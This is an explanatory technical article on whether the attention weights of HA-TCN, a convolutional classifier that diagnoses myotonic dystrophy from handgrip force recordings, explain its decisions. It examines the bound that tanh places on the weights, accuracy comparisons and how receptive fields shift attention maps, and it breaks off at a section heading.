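# Can attention weights explain a time-series classifier? The case of clinical handgrip signals

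## The handgrip test for myotonia and the networks that read it

A time-series classifier is a program that takes a sequence of measurements, such as a heartbeat trace or a record of grip force, and assigns it a class, such as "patient" or "healthy". Many classifiers are neural networks, and some of these compute an attention weight for each position in the sequence, which sets how much that position counts in an internal average. Researchers often plot the weights over the signal and present the plot as the reason for the decision, but they disagree about whether this is justified. In *Medical Time Series Classification with Hierarchical Attention-based Temporal Convolutional Networks*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to diagnose myotonic dystrophy, a muscle disease, from recordings of people squeezing a handle. This is a good case for examining the question because doctors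 already know which part of such a recording should matter.

### The disease and the grip test

Myotonic dystrophy type 1 is the most common muscular dystrophy that begins in adulthood. *Measuring Myotonia* (Sipos, Árvai et al., 2025) reports prevalence estimates from 0.5 to 18.1 per 100,000 people. The disease occurs when the DNA sequence CTG repeats too many times in a stretch of chromosome 19. Most people have fewer than 37 repeats, while people with the disease generally have more than 50 and the worst affected have several thousand. Inheriting the expanded stretch from one parent is enough to cause the disease. The RNA that cells make from it folds into hairpins and traps proteins needed to process RNA from other genes, so the damage extends well beyond muscle. Patients get early cataracts, irregular heart rhythms and insulin resistance, along with weakness that starts in the muscles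 farthest from the trunk.

The grip test assesses myotonia, in which a muscle is slow to relax after contracting, so a patient may struggle to release a door handle. Sipos and colleagues asked 139 healthy people and 31 patients to open the hand ten times, as fast as they could. Healthy people took four to five seconds on average, and patients took about six seconds longer. The researchers attribute the late release mainly to faulty chloride channels, and weakness, a separate symptom, to the loss of muscle fibres. Myotonia also changes from minute to minute, and relaxation often gets quicker as a patient repeats the movement, an effect doctors call warm-up.

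The quantitative myotonia assessment turns the symptom into a curve. The subject squeezes a handle with a force sensor in it, as hard as possible, for about three seconds, and then lets go as fast as possible. In the study by Lin and colleagues, pins held the hand in place so that stray arm movements would not disturb the signal. One trial was six squeezes with 10 to 12 seconds of rest between them, and each subject did two or three trials with ten minutes in between. Thirty-seven patients produced 467 recordings this way, one per squeeze, and 18 healthy people produced 270. This schedule probably blurs the data a little. If warm-up works as usual, a patient's sixth squeeze relaxes faster than the first, yet both recordings have the label "patient". (Sipos and colleagues let their patients do each relaxation test only once, for just this reason.)

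In each recording, force rises during the squeeze, stays near its maximum during the hold, and falls back to baseline during relaxation. The fall is abrupt in a healthy hand but more gradual in a hand with myotonia, where the last part of the return to baseline is especially slow.

### Timing the release

The usual summary of that slope is RT90-5, the time force takes to fall from 90 per cent of its maximum to 5 per cent. For a grip that peaks at 200 newtons, this is the time force takes to fall from 180 newtons to 10. Leaving out the two ends presumably avoids the moments that are hardest to time, when the hand first loosens and when the sensor finally settles.

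Relaxation time is a reliable measure of myotonia when the instrument is good. In *Computerized hand grip myometry reliably measures myotonia and muscle strength*, Moxley, Logigian and colleagues (2007) tested 29 patients and 17 healthy people, using software to record when force fell to 90, 75, 50, 10 and 5 per cent of its peak. The patients' times were reproducible on consecutive days. In 25 of the 29, the time from 90 to 5 per cent (RT90-5) was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the healthy mean, so even careful measurement missed four patients at that threshold. The delay was mainly in the fall from 50 to 5 per cent, not in the initial drop from 90 to 50. A doctor looking for myotonia would therefore look towards the end of the relaxation phase.

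Healthy people relax their grip in under a second on all the common versions of the measure, but the results do not agree very well. *Muscle Ultrasound Shear Wave Elastography as a Non-Invasive Biomarker in Myotonia* collects three sets of values. In 1983, Torres and colleagues timed the full fall in force from 100 per cent to zero in 18 healthy volunteers and got a mean of 0.69 seconds. Moxley's healthy subjects took 0.33 seconds from 90 per cent to 10. A later group of 35 volunteers took 0.17 seconds from 100 per cent to 10, about half as long as Moxley's subjects over a wider range. Some of that gap must come from instruments and procedures (a few studies measure from a preset target force instead of the subject's own maximum), so relaxation times from different clinics cannot be compared directly.

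Noise also makes RT90-5 less reliable, because the measure depends on the maximum and the baseline, and noise can distort both. Lin and colleagues attribute the noise to a very sensitive instrument, inconsistent instructions during data collection, and differences in subjects' underlying conditions and ability to do as the examiner asks. A single spike can raise the 90 per cent threshold. If a subject eases off before being told to let go, the timing can start too early. If the sensor settles at 12 newtons after the release instead of at zero, a curve that peaked at 200 never falls to the 5 per cent threshold of 10, and RT90-5 cannot be calculated until somebody corrects the baseline. Medical experts often have to check the results by hand.

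Measuring relaxation time requires a rule for when the relaxation phase starts. Earlier studies used the moment of peak force, but in a noisy hold the peak can fall almost anywhere in the three seconds. Lin and colleagues instead took every time step with a force above half the range between the lowest and highest readings, ranked these steps by force, kept the top 85 per cent, and used the latest of them as the start. They then measured the time from the 90th to the 5th *percentile* of the strength in that phase. Taken literally, this differs from the percentage of maximum force described in their introduction, because a percentile depends on how many time steps lie at each level of force, and so on how long the recording continues after the hand has let go. This may only be loose wording, but their simplest baseline for the networks was a conventional classifier that used this hand-built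 measure, and a poor version of the measure would have made the networks look better by comparison.

The newest large reliability study uses a camera instead of a force sensor. In *Prospective Study of Video Hand Opening Time as a Quantitative Measurement*, Leeuwenberg, Sansone and colleagues (2026) filmed 591 patients at 22 sites as they opened the hand after a maximal three-second grip, twice, five minutes apart. The median opening time was 3.9 seconds. The two attempts agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement) and a mean difference of 0.1 seconds. But the differences had a spread of 3.7 seconds, almost as large as the median. The test can therefore separate mild from severe cases across a large group but still be seconds out for one person on one attempt. In September 2026, the drug company Novartis reported that its candidate treatment del-desiran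 had failed to improve video hand opening time, the main goal of its trial, according to pharmaphorum's *Novartis falls sharply on another major R&D setback* (2026).

### From a force curve to a class

A neural network does not need RT90-5 because it takes the force curve itself as input. Lin and colleagues cut or padded every recording to 750 time steps and rescaled the force to lie between 0 and 1. Patients grip more weakly than healthy people, but if each recording was rescaled separately, as the description suggests, most of that difference disappears and the network has to rely on the shape of the curve.

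The network turns the 750 numbers into a single output between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the subject is a patient. The output depends on a large set of internal numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts gradually until the outputs fit the known diagnoses of the training subjects. This procedure does not specify which part of the curve the network should use. If sensor noise happened to differ between the two groups, the network would learn to use the noise as readily as the relaxation phase.

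The network has several layers between its input and output. At each position in a layer, it computes a short list of numbers, a vector called the *activation* at that position. Each number can be thought of as a measure of how strongly some pattern is present around that point in the signal, although a doctor might not recognise the pattern.

A *convolution* computes activations by sliding a small filter along the signal, multiplying the values under the filter by the filter's weights, and adding up the results. For example, a filter with weights 1, 0 and −1 detects falling force. On a falling stretch with forces 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 it gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and on a steady hold at 0.8 it gives 0. In a real network, training sets the weights. A second layer slides its own filters over the outputs of the first, so it covers a longer stretch of signal. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) stacks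 such layers and computes the output at each position only from present and past time steps. The handgrip network of Lin and colleagues is a TCN with attention on top.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Lin and colleagues tested for comparison, processes the sequence in order and keeps a running summary. At each step it mixes the new input into the summary, and its parameters determine how much of the old content remains. The LSTM's activation, or *hidden state*, is a reading of this summary at one step, so it contains traces of earlier inputs as well as the current one.

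Either way, the network produces a long row of activations that it must reduce to one decision. The standard TCN takes the simplest approach and uses only the last activation. Lin and colleagues suspected that a single vector may be too brief a summary of a complicated sequence, so they used attention instead.

### Attention as a weighted average

Call the activations $h_1, \dots, h_T$. A small trained function gives each of them a score $e_t$. A *softmax* then converts the scores, whatever their size, into positive numbers that sum to one: it raises the constant $e \approx 2.718$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. These numbers are the attention weights $\alpha_t$, and the network uses them to average the activations into one context vector $c$:

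$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}\exp(e_s)}, \qquad c=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t h_t$$

A final layer computes the class from $c$.

In an example with three positions, the first falls in the squeeze, the second in the hold and the third in the relaxation phase, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Dividing each by their total, 11.107, gives weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. If the activations are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), the first entry of the context vector is 0.090 × 2 + 0.245 × 1 + 0.665 × 0 = 0.425, and the second is 0.090 × 0 + 0.245 × 1 + 0.665 × 3 = 2.240. A plain average would be (1, 1.33), so attention has moved the result considerably closer to the third position's activations. Suppose the final layer subtracts the first entry from the second to get a score of 1.815 for "patient", and the score for "healthy" is fixed at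 0. A softmax over these two scores gives a probability of 0.86 that the subject is a patient. An attention map of this recording would highlight the relaxation phase, which has two thirds of the total weight.

The idea came from machine translation. Earlier systems packed a whole sentence into a single fixed vector. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2015), which first circulated in 2014, instead computed a new weighted sum over the source sentence for each word of the translation. A small network set the weights by scoring how well each source position matched the next word. Bahdanau and colleagues described the result as a soft alignment between the two sentences, and found on inspection that the alignments "agree well with our intuition". It was natural to treat the weights as an explanation, since anyone who knows both languages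 can check whether the French word for "dog" drew on the English one. Researchers then began to add attention to text classifiers and draw the weights as heat maps over the words, on the presumption, as *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) describes it, that a word's weight is proportional to its relevance. Some findings encouraged them. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites Vig and Belinkov's finding that attention in the middle layers of a language model lines up with grammatical relations between words. By 2019 Lin and colleagues stated as background that the size of an attention weight is proportional to the relevance of its segment to the decision. But a handgrip classifier produces one answer for a whole recording, so its weights don't align two sequences and cannot be checked in the same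 way as a translation's.

Lin and colleagues wanted explanations because doctors need to be certain that a diagnosis rests on real causes and not on systematic biases in the data. Suppose a doctor feeds in a new recording and the network returns "patient", with the falling part of the curve in red. The doctor will probably find this reassuring, because myotonia shows in the falling part. Yet the red would look just as reassuring if the output had depended on something else, such as a quirk of the sensor. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the more general point that observing an attention pattern does not prove that the prediction depended on it. What must be true of the network for the red stretch to explain why it returned "patient"?

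## How the handgrip network computes its attention weights

Whether the attention weights can explain the classifier depends partly on their formula, which limits how much any one part of the recording can count. Lin and colleagues' network is called HA-TCN (hierarchical attention-based temporal convolutional network). It is "hierarchical" because it uses attention twice, first over the positions within each layer and then over the layers.

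### Two layers of filters

HA-TCN passes the 750 rescaled force readings, $x_1, \dots, x_{750}$, through two convolutional layers that follow the TCN design in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2018). Each layer's output is as long as its input.

Every filter in the first layer covers 50 consecutive readings (its *kernel size* is 50). If its weights are $f_0, \dots, f_{49}$, its result at time $t$ is

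$$f_0x_t+f_1x_{t-1}+\dots+f_{49}x_{t-49}.$$

Near the start of the recording, where there are fewer than 49 earlier readings, the network uses zeros for the missing ones. The layer has $C$ such filters, so it produces a vector of $C$ numbers at each time step. Side by side, these vectors form a matrix $H_1$ with $C$ rows and 750 columns.

The second layer processes $H_1$ in the same way but with a *dilation* of 2, which means that its filters skip every other position. Fifty filter weights then span 99 positions, so the network takes in a longer piece of signal without extra computation. This produces a second matrix, $H_2$, of the same size. Bai and colleagues also used residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train, but Lin and colleagues left these out.

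### Weighting the positions, then the layers

For each layer $i$, HA-TCN computes a row of attention weights $\alpha_i$ and a pooled vector $\gamma_i$:

$$\alpha_i=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\tanh(w_i^{\top}H_i)\big), \qquad \gamma_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(H_i\alpha_i^{\top}\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is a column of $C$ learned numbers, one per filter, that stay the same for every recording. The symbol $\top$ turns a column into a row or vice versa. Multiplying $w_i^{\top}$ by $H_i$ gives one raw score per time step, a weighted sum of the $C$ activations at that step. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squeezes each score into the range from −1 to 1. It barely changes scores near zero, but it turns 2 into 0.96 and 10 into almost exactly 1. The softmax converts the 750 squeezed scores into the weights $\alpha_i$, and $H_i\alpha_i^{\top}$ is the weighted average of the activations. ReLU then replaces any negative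 entry of that average with zero.

The network then places $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ side by side in a matrix $M$ and repeats the operation with another trained vector, $w$:

$$\alpha=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\tanh(w^{\top}M)\big), \qquad \gamma=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(M\alpha^{\top}\big)$$

This time $\alpha$ holds only two weights, one for each layer. The network computes its final output from $\gamma$, a vector of $C$ numbers. (The last ReLU changes nothing, since an average of non-negative vectors is never negative.)

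The tanh limits how much the weights can differ. Take the three activations from the earlier example, (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), and suppose that $w_i$ is (−0.5, 0.5). The raw scores are −1, 0 and 1.5, tanh makes them −0.76, 0 and 0.91, and the softmax gives weights of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.63. If training makes $w_i$ ten times larger, the raw scores become −10, 0 and 15. A softmax applied directly to these would give the third position practically all the weight. With tanh, the scores become approximately −1, 0 and 1, and the third position gets a weight of 0.665. Scaling $w_i$ up further would leave the weights practically unchanged.

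### A ceiling on every weight

Since every score lies between −1 and 1, its exponential lies between 0.37 and 2.72. The largest weight in a layer can therefore be at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the smallest. With three positions this leaves room for a clear favourite, but with 750 it does not. In the most extreme case one time step scores 1 and the other 749 score −1, and the weight of the favoured step is

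$$\frac{e}{e+749e^{-1}}=\frac{e^2}{e^2+749}\approx 0.0098.$$

So no single step can reach 1 per cent of the weight. (Under equal weights, each would have 0.13 per cent.)

The same reasoning applies to groups. If $k$ steps score 1 and the rest score −1, the $k$ steps together hold

$$\frac{ke^2}{ke^2+(750-k)}.$$

For the top tenth of the recording, $k=75$, this limit is 45 per cent. It takes at least 90 steps to hold half the weight. Real weights are probably flatter, because reaching the limit requires every favoured step to have the maximum score and every other step the minimum. Tanh is almost flat near those extremes, so training gets only small gradients there. If the top tenth scored 0.5 and everything else −0.5, the top tenth would hold 23 per cent of the weight.

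This is a special case of a general result. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that when the scores of $n$ positions differ by at most $\delta$, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. *Sessa* (2026) gives the same bounds and calls such weights near-uniform, and *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) gives the upper bound for scores between $-B$ and $B$. In HA-TCN, $B=1$, so $\delta$ is at most 2 however long the network is trained.

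The bound also affects the choice between layers, where it keeps each of the two weights between 12 and 88 per cent.

To draw a map, Lin and colleagues take the layer with the larger weight and select the time steps with the top 10 per cent of its attention weights. These steps hold at most 45 per cent of that layer's weight and at most 40 per cent of the weight across both layers (0.88 × 0.45), so the map leaves out more than half of the weight behind the decision. The map also doesn't show how uneven the weights are, because a tenth of the steps will always be in the top tenth. A network with almost equal weights would produce a map just as crisp as one whose top steps held the full 45 per cent.

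Despite the ceiling, attention could still change the pooled vector a good deal by raising the contribution of a tenth of the recording from 10 per cent of the average to 45 per cent. But HA-TCN cannot use its weights to ignore the rest of the curve, although a reader of the map might think it does.

### Attention without the ceiling

Many other networks have no such limit. In the language models that Veličković and colleagues examined, each score is a product of two vectors that the network computes with trained weights, and larger trained weights allow larger differences between scores. They fed about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text) of program code to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each attention unit. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one, with maxima of 14.8 and 32.7. With a gap of 5.7, one step out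 of 750 could receive up to 28 per cent of the weight, and with a gap of 14.8 it could receive virtually all of it.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives how far the scores of a favoured group of steps must exceed the rest for the group to hold a given share of the attention weight, and shows that this gap must grow with the logarithm of the sequence length. In a sequence of 750 steps, the gap must be about 4.4 for 75 steps to hold 90 per cent of the weight, and 6.6 for one step to hold half. The gap in HA-TCN is never more than 2.

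The designer of a time-series classifier can easily avoid the ceiling by applying tanh before the trained weighted sum instead of after it, so that the sum can grow as large as the trained weights allow. *Sea-Net* (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) describes a small classifier for cheap devices, one version of which does this. That version also divides the scores by a temperature, a positive number that the network learns. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring steps. Adding a temperature of 0.25 to HA-TCN would raise the greatest possible ratio between two weights from 7.4 to almost 3,000, and the top tenth of the steps could then hold over 99 per cent of the total weight. A map of the top tenth would then leave out very little of the weight, but only if training had produced weights that concentrated.

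### Accuracy on the handgrip recordings

Lin and colleagues tested the models on all 737 recordings, 467 of them from patients. For ten-fold cross-validation, they split the subjects into ten groups, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. Splitting by subject matters because one person's squeezes resemble each other, so a network trained and tested on recordings from the same hand could score well by recognising the hand.

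The baseline that used RT90-5 was a support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary between two classes. The LSTMs processed the signal in blocks of ten time steps, and the bidirectional version also processed it backwards. Lin and colleagues ran each network five times on every fold, with different random starting weights each time.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | F1 score |
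|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on RT90-5 | 88.40 | not given | 0.85 |
| LSTM | 92.38 | 2.49 | 0.94 |
| TCN | 93.02 | 2.38 | 0.93 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 93.26 | 1.85 | 0.94 |
| LSTM with attention | 93.58 | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| HA-TCN | 93.82 | 2.30 | 0.95 |
| Bidirectional LSTM with attention | 94.00 | 2.20 | 0.94 |

A program that always answered "patient" would be right 63 per cent of the time, so every model learned something from the data. The F1 score, which combines the share of "patient" predictions that are correct with the share of patients' recordings that the model identifies, is harder to interpret here. With this mix of classes, an accuracy of 88.4 per cent over all recordings implies an F1 score for patients of at least 0.90, so the SVM's 0.85 must have been calculated differently, perhaps as an average over folds.

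The six networks are too close together to rank. Lin and colleagues call their performance similar, and the best beats the worst by 1.6 points, less than most of the standard deviations. There are only 55 subjects, with about 13 recordings each, so a model that misclassified every recording from one more person would lose about 1.8 points, which is more than the gap between the plain LSTM and the best network. The SVM is further behind, trailing HA-TCN by 5.4 points, or roughly 40 recordings (three people's worth), although the odd definition of RT90-5 may account for some of the difference.

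Adding attention raised the LSTM's accuracy by 1.2 points and the bidirectional LSTM's by 0.7, which amount to only about nine recordings and five. HA-TCN beat the TCN by 0.8 points, but this comparison barely tests attention, because the two networks differ in almost everything else. The TCN in the table had eight layers of residual blocks and a kernel size of 7, while HA-TCN had two plain layers and a kernel size of 50.

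### Depth, or how far back the last activation reaches

In a second, fairer experiment, Lin and colleagues gave both networks a kernel size of 50 and the same dilations, and varied the depth from two to eight layers. HA-TCN was already accurate with two layers and gained little from more. The TCN did relatively poorly with two layers and improved as it got deeper, but it was less accurate than HA-TCN at every depth. It also took longer to train each time, because each of its blocks contains two convolutions instead of one.

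Lin and colleagues suspect that the TCN's reliance on its last activation is to blame. This is plausible, but for the shallow networks there is a more basic explanation. Each convolution with kernel size 50 and dilation $d$ reaches $49d$ positions further back. In a TCN with two blocks, two convolutions have dilation 1 and two have dilation 2, so the last activation depends on only

$$1+2\times49\times(1+2)=295$$

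of the 750 time steps. Everything before step 456 is invisible to the classifier. Yet the maps that Lin and colleagues drew from HA-TCN peak near step 350, so the two-layer TCN may simply have missed much of the release. Three blocks would reach back 687 steps and four would cover the entire recording. From four layers on, the TCN's remaining deficit needs another explanation, and a cramped final vector is a reasonable candidate.

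HA-TCN avoids this problem by pooling activations from the whole recording, but a plain average does that too. Training the same network with every within-layer weight fixed at 1/750 would show whether the unequal weights helped, but Lin and colleagues did not try this.

### Attention against plain averaging

*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) reports similar comparisons on other data, with different pooling methods attached to MOMENT, a pretrained time-series model. On FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings, the smallest version of the model got 76 per cent accuracy from the last activation alone, 88 from a plain average, 93 from a sum and 94 from attention. The sum treats every position equally, as the average does, yet it nearly matched attention. On ECG200, a set of heartbeat recordings, the sum got 80 per cent, attention 79 and the average 65. Ennadir and colleagues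 suggest that the larger numbers in a sum produce stronger gradients and so faster learning. Some of attention's lead over averaging may therefore come from how well each version trained rather than from picking out the right moments.

Attention brought little benefit on average in the broadest comparison. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) replaced plain averaging with attention in three convolutional networks and tested them on 85 public datasets. Mean accuracy rose from 84.3 to 84.6 per cent in one network and from 85.3 to 85.5 in another, but fell from 82.8 to 78.1 in the third. On a synthetic dataset of web traffic, where a short distortion in a long signal usually determines the class, attention raised the average over the three networks from 85.0 to 87.4 per cent. Unlike HA-TCN, these networks give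 each step its own weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to one. They also added position information and other changes along with the attention, so the weights alone may not account for the gains or the losses.

The evidence that attention was needed for accuracy on the handgrip data is therefore weak. The gains in the table amount to fewer recordings than one subject contributed, and the depth experiment mostly shows the benefit of using the whole curve. Since HA-TCN's weights cannot differ much from one another, a version with uniform weights would probably also have come close to 93.8 per cent. If so, the network's accuracy is not evidence that its attention found the right part of the recording.

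## From an attended position back to the time steps behind it

HA-TCN assigns its attention weights to activations, not to force readings. To shade the recording by attention weight, a researcher must therefore work out which readings each heavily weighted activation depends on. The usual assumption that a weight shows the relevance of its part of the input leaves out this step. Some activations depend on a short stretch of the signal and others on all of it, so the step can be small or large.

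### What an LSTM state carries

At each update, an LSTM multiplies its running summary by the *forget gate*, a set of numbers between 0 and 1, and then adds new content. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) showed that this gate largely determines how much influence an early input keeps. If the gate stays at 0.9, an input keeps 35 per cent of its influence after ten updates and 1.5 per cent after 40. At 0.99, it keeps 67 per cent after 40. The network recomputes the gate at every update, with a separate value for each entry of the summary, so no single number describes how far back the summary reaches.

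The handgrip LSTM made 75 updates per recording, one for each block of ten time steps. A state in the relaxation phase might therefore reflect mostly the last few blocks, or it might still contain information from the start of the squeeze. In the bidirectional version, any state can depend on the entire recording.

The same problem arises with text. Tutek and Šnajder point out in *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) that a weight on a word's hidden state refers to the word in its context, not to the word alone. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues measured how alike the states within a text are by averaging the cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all the states. This average ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On hospital records labelled for diabetes it was 0.61, compared with 0.02 for vectors pointing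 in random directions. Their LSTM also gave 28.6 per cent of its attention to punctuation in Yelp reviews, where punctuation made up 11 per cent of the tokens. They suggest that the states may summarise the whole context, in which case a comma's state could hold information about the sentence before it. The similarity alone doesn't prove this, since states could share a large common component for other reasons. Likewise, a classifier that gives a large weight to the flat stretch after the release in a handgrip recording might be making sensible use of a state that still holds information about the release.

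Tutek and Šnajder tried four ways to tie each state more closely to its own word: adding the word's input vector to the state, appending it, penalising the distance between the two, and training the network to fill in masked words as well as to classify. Any of these can make a state retain more of its own input, but none prevents it from also carrying information from other inputs.

Attention can also greatly improve a prediction without making it easy to find the time steps behind it. Ismail and colleagues generated series of 100 steps in which only a block within the first 30 determined the class. A plain LSTM got 53 per cent accuracy, barely above chance, and an LSTM with attention over its states got 100 per cent. Yet a map of the attention network's input gradients overlapped with the true block by only 0.048, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their own design, which applies attention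 to the inputs before they enter the LSTM, scored higher, but still only 0.103.

### The reach of a convolutional activation

An activation in a convolutional layer can depend only on a fixed-length stretch of the input, called its *receptive field*. In HA-TCN, the first layer's filters reach back 49 positions and the second layer's 98, so a second-layer activation has a receptive field of 1 + 49 + 98 = 148 time steps.

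For a network that doubles its dilation at every layer, Lin and colleagues give the start of the field as

$$s=\max\big(0,\;t-(2^{i+1}-1)(l-1)\big),$$

where $t$ is the position of the activation, $i$ is the layer and $l$ is the kernel size, with both layers and time steps numbered from 0. For the second layer of HA-TCN, $i=1$ and $l=50$, so the field starts at $t-147$. It ends at $t$ because the filters never use later readings.

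Lin and colleagues contrast this with the LSTM, whose receptive field they call unknown, and conclude that HA-TCN "can track the exact origin of relevant segments". Their map starts from the 75 positions with the largest attention weights in the higher-weighted layer. Call this set of attended positions $RT$. For every time step $j$, they count how many of these positions have $j$ in their field:

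$$\mathrm{Freq}_j=\sum_{t\in RT}\mathbf{1}\,[\,s_t\le j\le t\,]$$

The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $s_t$ is the start of the field of position $t$. The time steps with the top 10 per cent of counts form the highlighted segment.

Suppose the second layer has the larger weight and the attended positions are 400 to 474. The field of position 400 runs from step 253 to step 400, and the field of position 474 runs from step 327 to step 474. This gives the following counts.

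| Time steps | Number of attended positions with the step in their field |
|---|---|
| 0 to 252 | 0 |
| 253 to 326 | rises from 1 to 74 |
| 327 to 400 | 75 |
| 401 to 474 | falls from 74 to 1 |
| 475 to 749 | 0 |

The highlight covers the 74 steps from 327 to 400, plus either step 326 or step 401, which tie for the last place. It ends almost exactly where the attended positions begin.

This displacement is reasonable in itself, because the activation at position 437 summarises earlier readings and shading step 437 alone would also be misleading. But it always moves the map of a compact group of attended positions back by half the reach of the field, here 73.5 steps or about a tenth of the recording. The published curves peak near step 350, so if the second layer was the one chosen, the attended positions behind them were probably centred near 420.

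If it was the first layer, the shift is only 24.5 steps, and attention to positions 400 to 474 would highlight steps from about 375 to 450. The choice between the two layers can depend on across-layer weights as close as 0.51 and 0.49, so a trivial change in the network could move the highlight by 49 steps.

Networks that use readings on both sides of a position avoid the displacement. *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes* (2023) gives separate formulas for the left and right ends of a receptive field. The formulas also account for padding and for filters that move several steps at a time. With equal padding on both sides, the field is centred on the activation.

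### How much detail the count can show

One attended position adds 1 to the count of all 148 steps in its receptive field, which is a fifth of the recording. A sensor glitch that lasts only for step 350 can affect second-layer activations from position 350 to position 497. If the network attends to the first 75 of these positions, the highlight runs from step 277 to step 350, and if it attends to the last 75, from step 350 to step 423. In both cases the glitch is at the edge of the highlight and has the same count as the other 73 steps in it. A doctor could easily mistake this highlight for attention to the slope of the curve.

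The count can also leave the steps behind some attended positions off the map. Suppose 38 of the attended positions lie between 250 and 287 and the other 37 between 500 and 536. The first group gives steps 140 to 250 a count of 38, and the second gives steps 389 to 500 a count of 37. Because 111 steps have the higher count and the map shows only about 75, it shows none of the steps behind the second group, even though that group is almost as large as the first.

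Steps near the end of the recording can only get low counts because few positions follow them. None of the last 74 steps can reach a count of 75, whatever the attention weights are. This could matter for myotonia, where the last part of the return to baseline is especially slow, but only if that part falls near the end of the 750 steps.

Adding layers makes the maps less informative. With a kernel size of 50, the receptive field of a fourth-layer activation covers 736 steps. If the network attended to positions 400 to 474 in that layer, all 75 receptive fields would contain every step from 0 to 400, so more than half the recording would share the map's highest value. The handgrip maps are more specific than this because HA-TCN has only two layers.

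### Unequal influence within a field

The receptive field of an LSTM state is known to include every step up to that one, but not how much each step influences the state. The same question arises for HA-TCN, since the count treats all 148 steps in a field as equally important.

They do not have equal access to the activation. A reading 147 steps back can affect a second-layer activation only through the oldest weight in both filters. A reading 73 steps back can do so along 25 paths, for example 49 steps back through the first layer's filter and 24 through the second's, or 1 and 72. Moving back from the activation, the number of paths climbs from 1 to 25, stays at 25 for 52 steps, and falls to 1 again. The 52 steps in the middle make up 35 per cent of the field but have 52 per cent of the paths. (This counts one filter per layer. With more filters in the first layer, the same pattern repeats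 for each.)

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the theoretical receptive field, which contains every input that can affect an activation, from the *effective* receptive field, which contains only the inputs with a non-negligible effect. *Convolutional Neural Networks in Vis-NIR Chemometrics* (Passos, 2026) applies this distinction to one-dimensional light spectra, where the theoretical field determines which wavelengths the model can use and the effective field determines which ones it does use.

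Luo and colleagues measure the effect of an input by the gradient, which is how much the activation changes per small change in that input. They proved that in a deep stack of similar linear layers with random weights, the variance of the gradient approaches a bell shape around the centre of the field. The width of the bell grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to that number, so the effective field takes up a smaller share of the theoretical field as layers are added.

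HA-TCN is too shallow for this result to apply in full. Before training, the variance of its gradients should follow the number of paths, which gives a flat top with sloping sides rather than a bell. A reading in the middle of the field has 25 times as many paths as one at the edge, so it would typically have five times the effect (the square root of 25). In the worked example, weighting every step by its paths lowers the two ends of the plateau, steps 327 and 400, to 71 per cent of the value at the centre, but the same 75 steps still rank highest. The plain count is therefore a decent approximation for an untrained HA-TCN.

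Training can change the effective field a good deal. Luo and colleagues trained an image-segmentation network with a theoretical field 505 pixels wide, and its effective field grew from about 100 pixels to about 150. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) examines nine one-dimensional networks that predict a curve from scattered points. It measures the share of squared gradient that lies within a distance of 1 from the predicted point, on an axis from −3 to 3. For an ordinary convolutional network, the share was practically 100 per cent before and after training, on all three kinds of signal. Another network, whose theoretical field spans the whole axis, also started at about 100 per cent. Two networks that process frequencies started at 25 to 29 per cent. After training, they reached 59 and 44 per cent on periodic signals, but 70 and 96 per cent on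 signals where only nearby points were related. The effective field therefore depends on the training data as well as the design.

The frequency count depends only on the attention weights, the kernel size and the dilations, so it does not reflect what the filters learned in training. Suppose that training left only the ten most recent weights of each filter noticeably different from zero. Each activation would then depend on 28 readings, and attending to positions 400 to 474 would mean using readings centred near step 423. The count would still place the highlight near step 363, 60 steps too early.

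The theoretical field is no help with Rehman and Mondal's small classifier, because it is longer than the input. The classifier's widest filters, stacked in six blocks of two, give a theoretical field of more than 2,000 steps, while the web-traffic series have 1,008. Rehman and Mondal still describe each activation as a summary of a local region, and the classifier's maps rank the steps that determine the class fairly well, scoring 0.765 where 1 is a perfect ranking. The effective field must be much narrower than the theoretical one, probably in part because the network has residual connections, which Luo and colleagues found to shrink the effective field.

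(The terms are easy to confuse. Francis and Darr (2025), in *Interpretable AI for Time-Series*, report an "effective receptive field" of about 200 steps for a heartbeat classifier and credit the method to Luo and colleagues, but their formula uses only kernel sizes and strides, so the figure is a theoretical field. *Seasonal and Quantum-inspired Models for Neutron Monitor Time Series Forecasting* (2026) attaches the same name to the formula that gives 148 for HA-TCN.)

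### A count weighted by gradients

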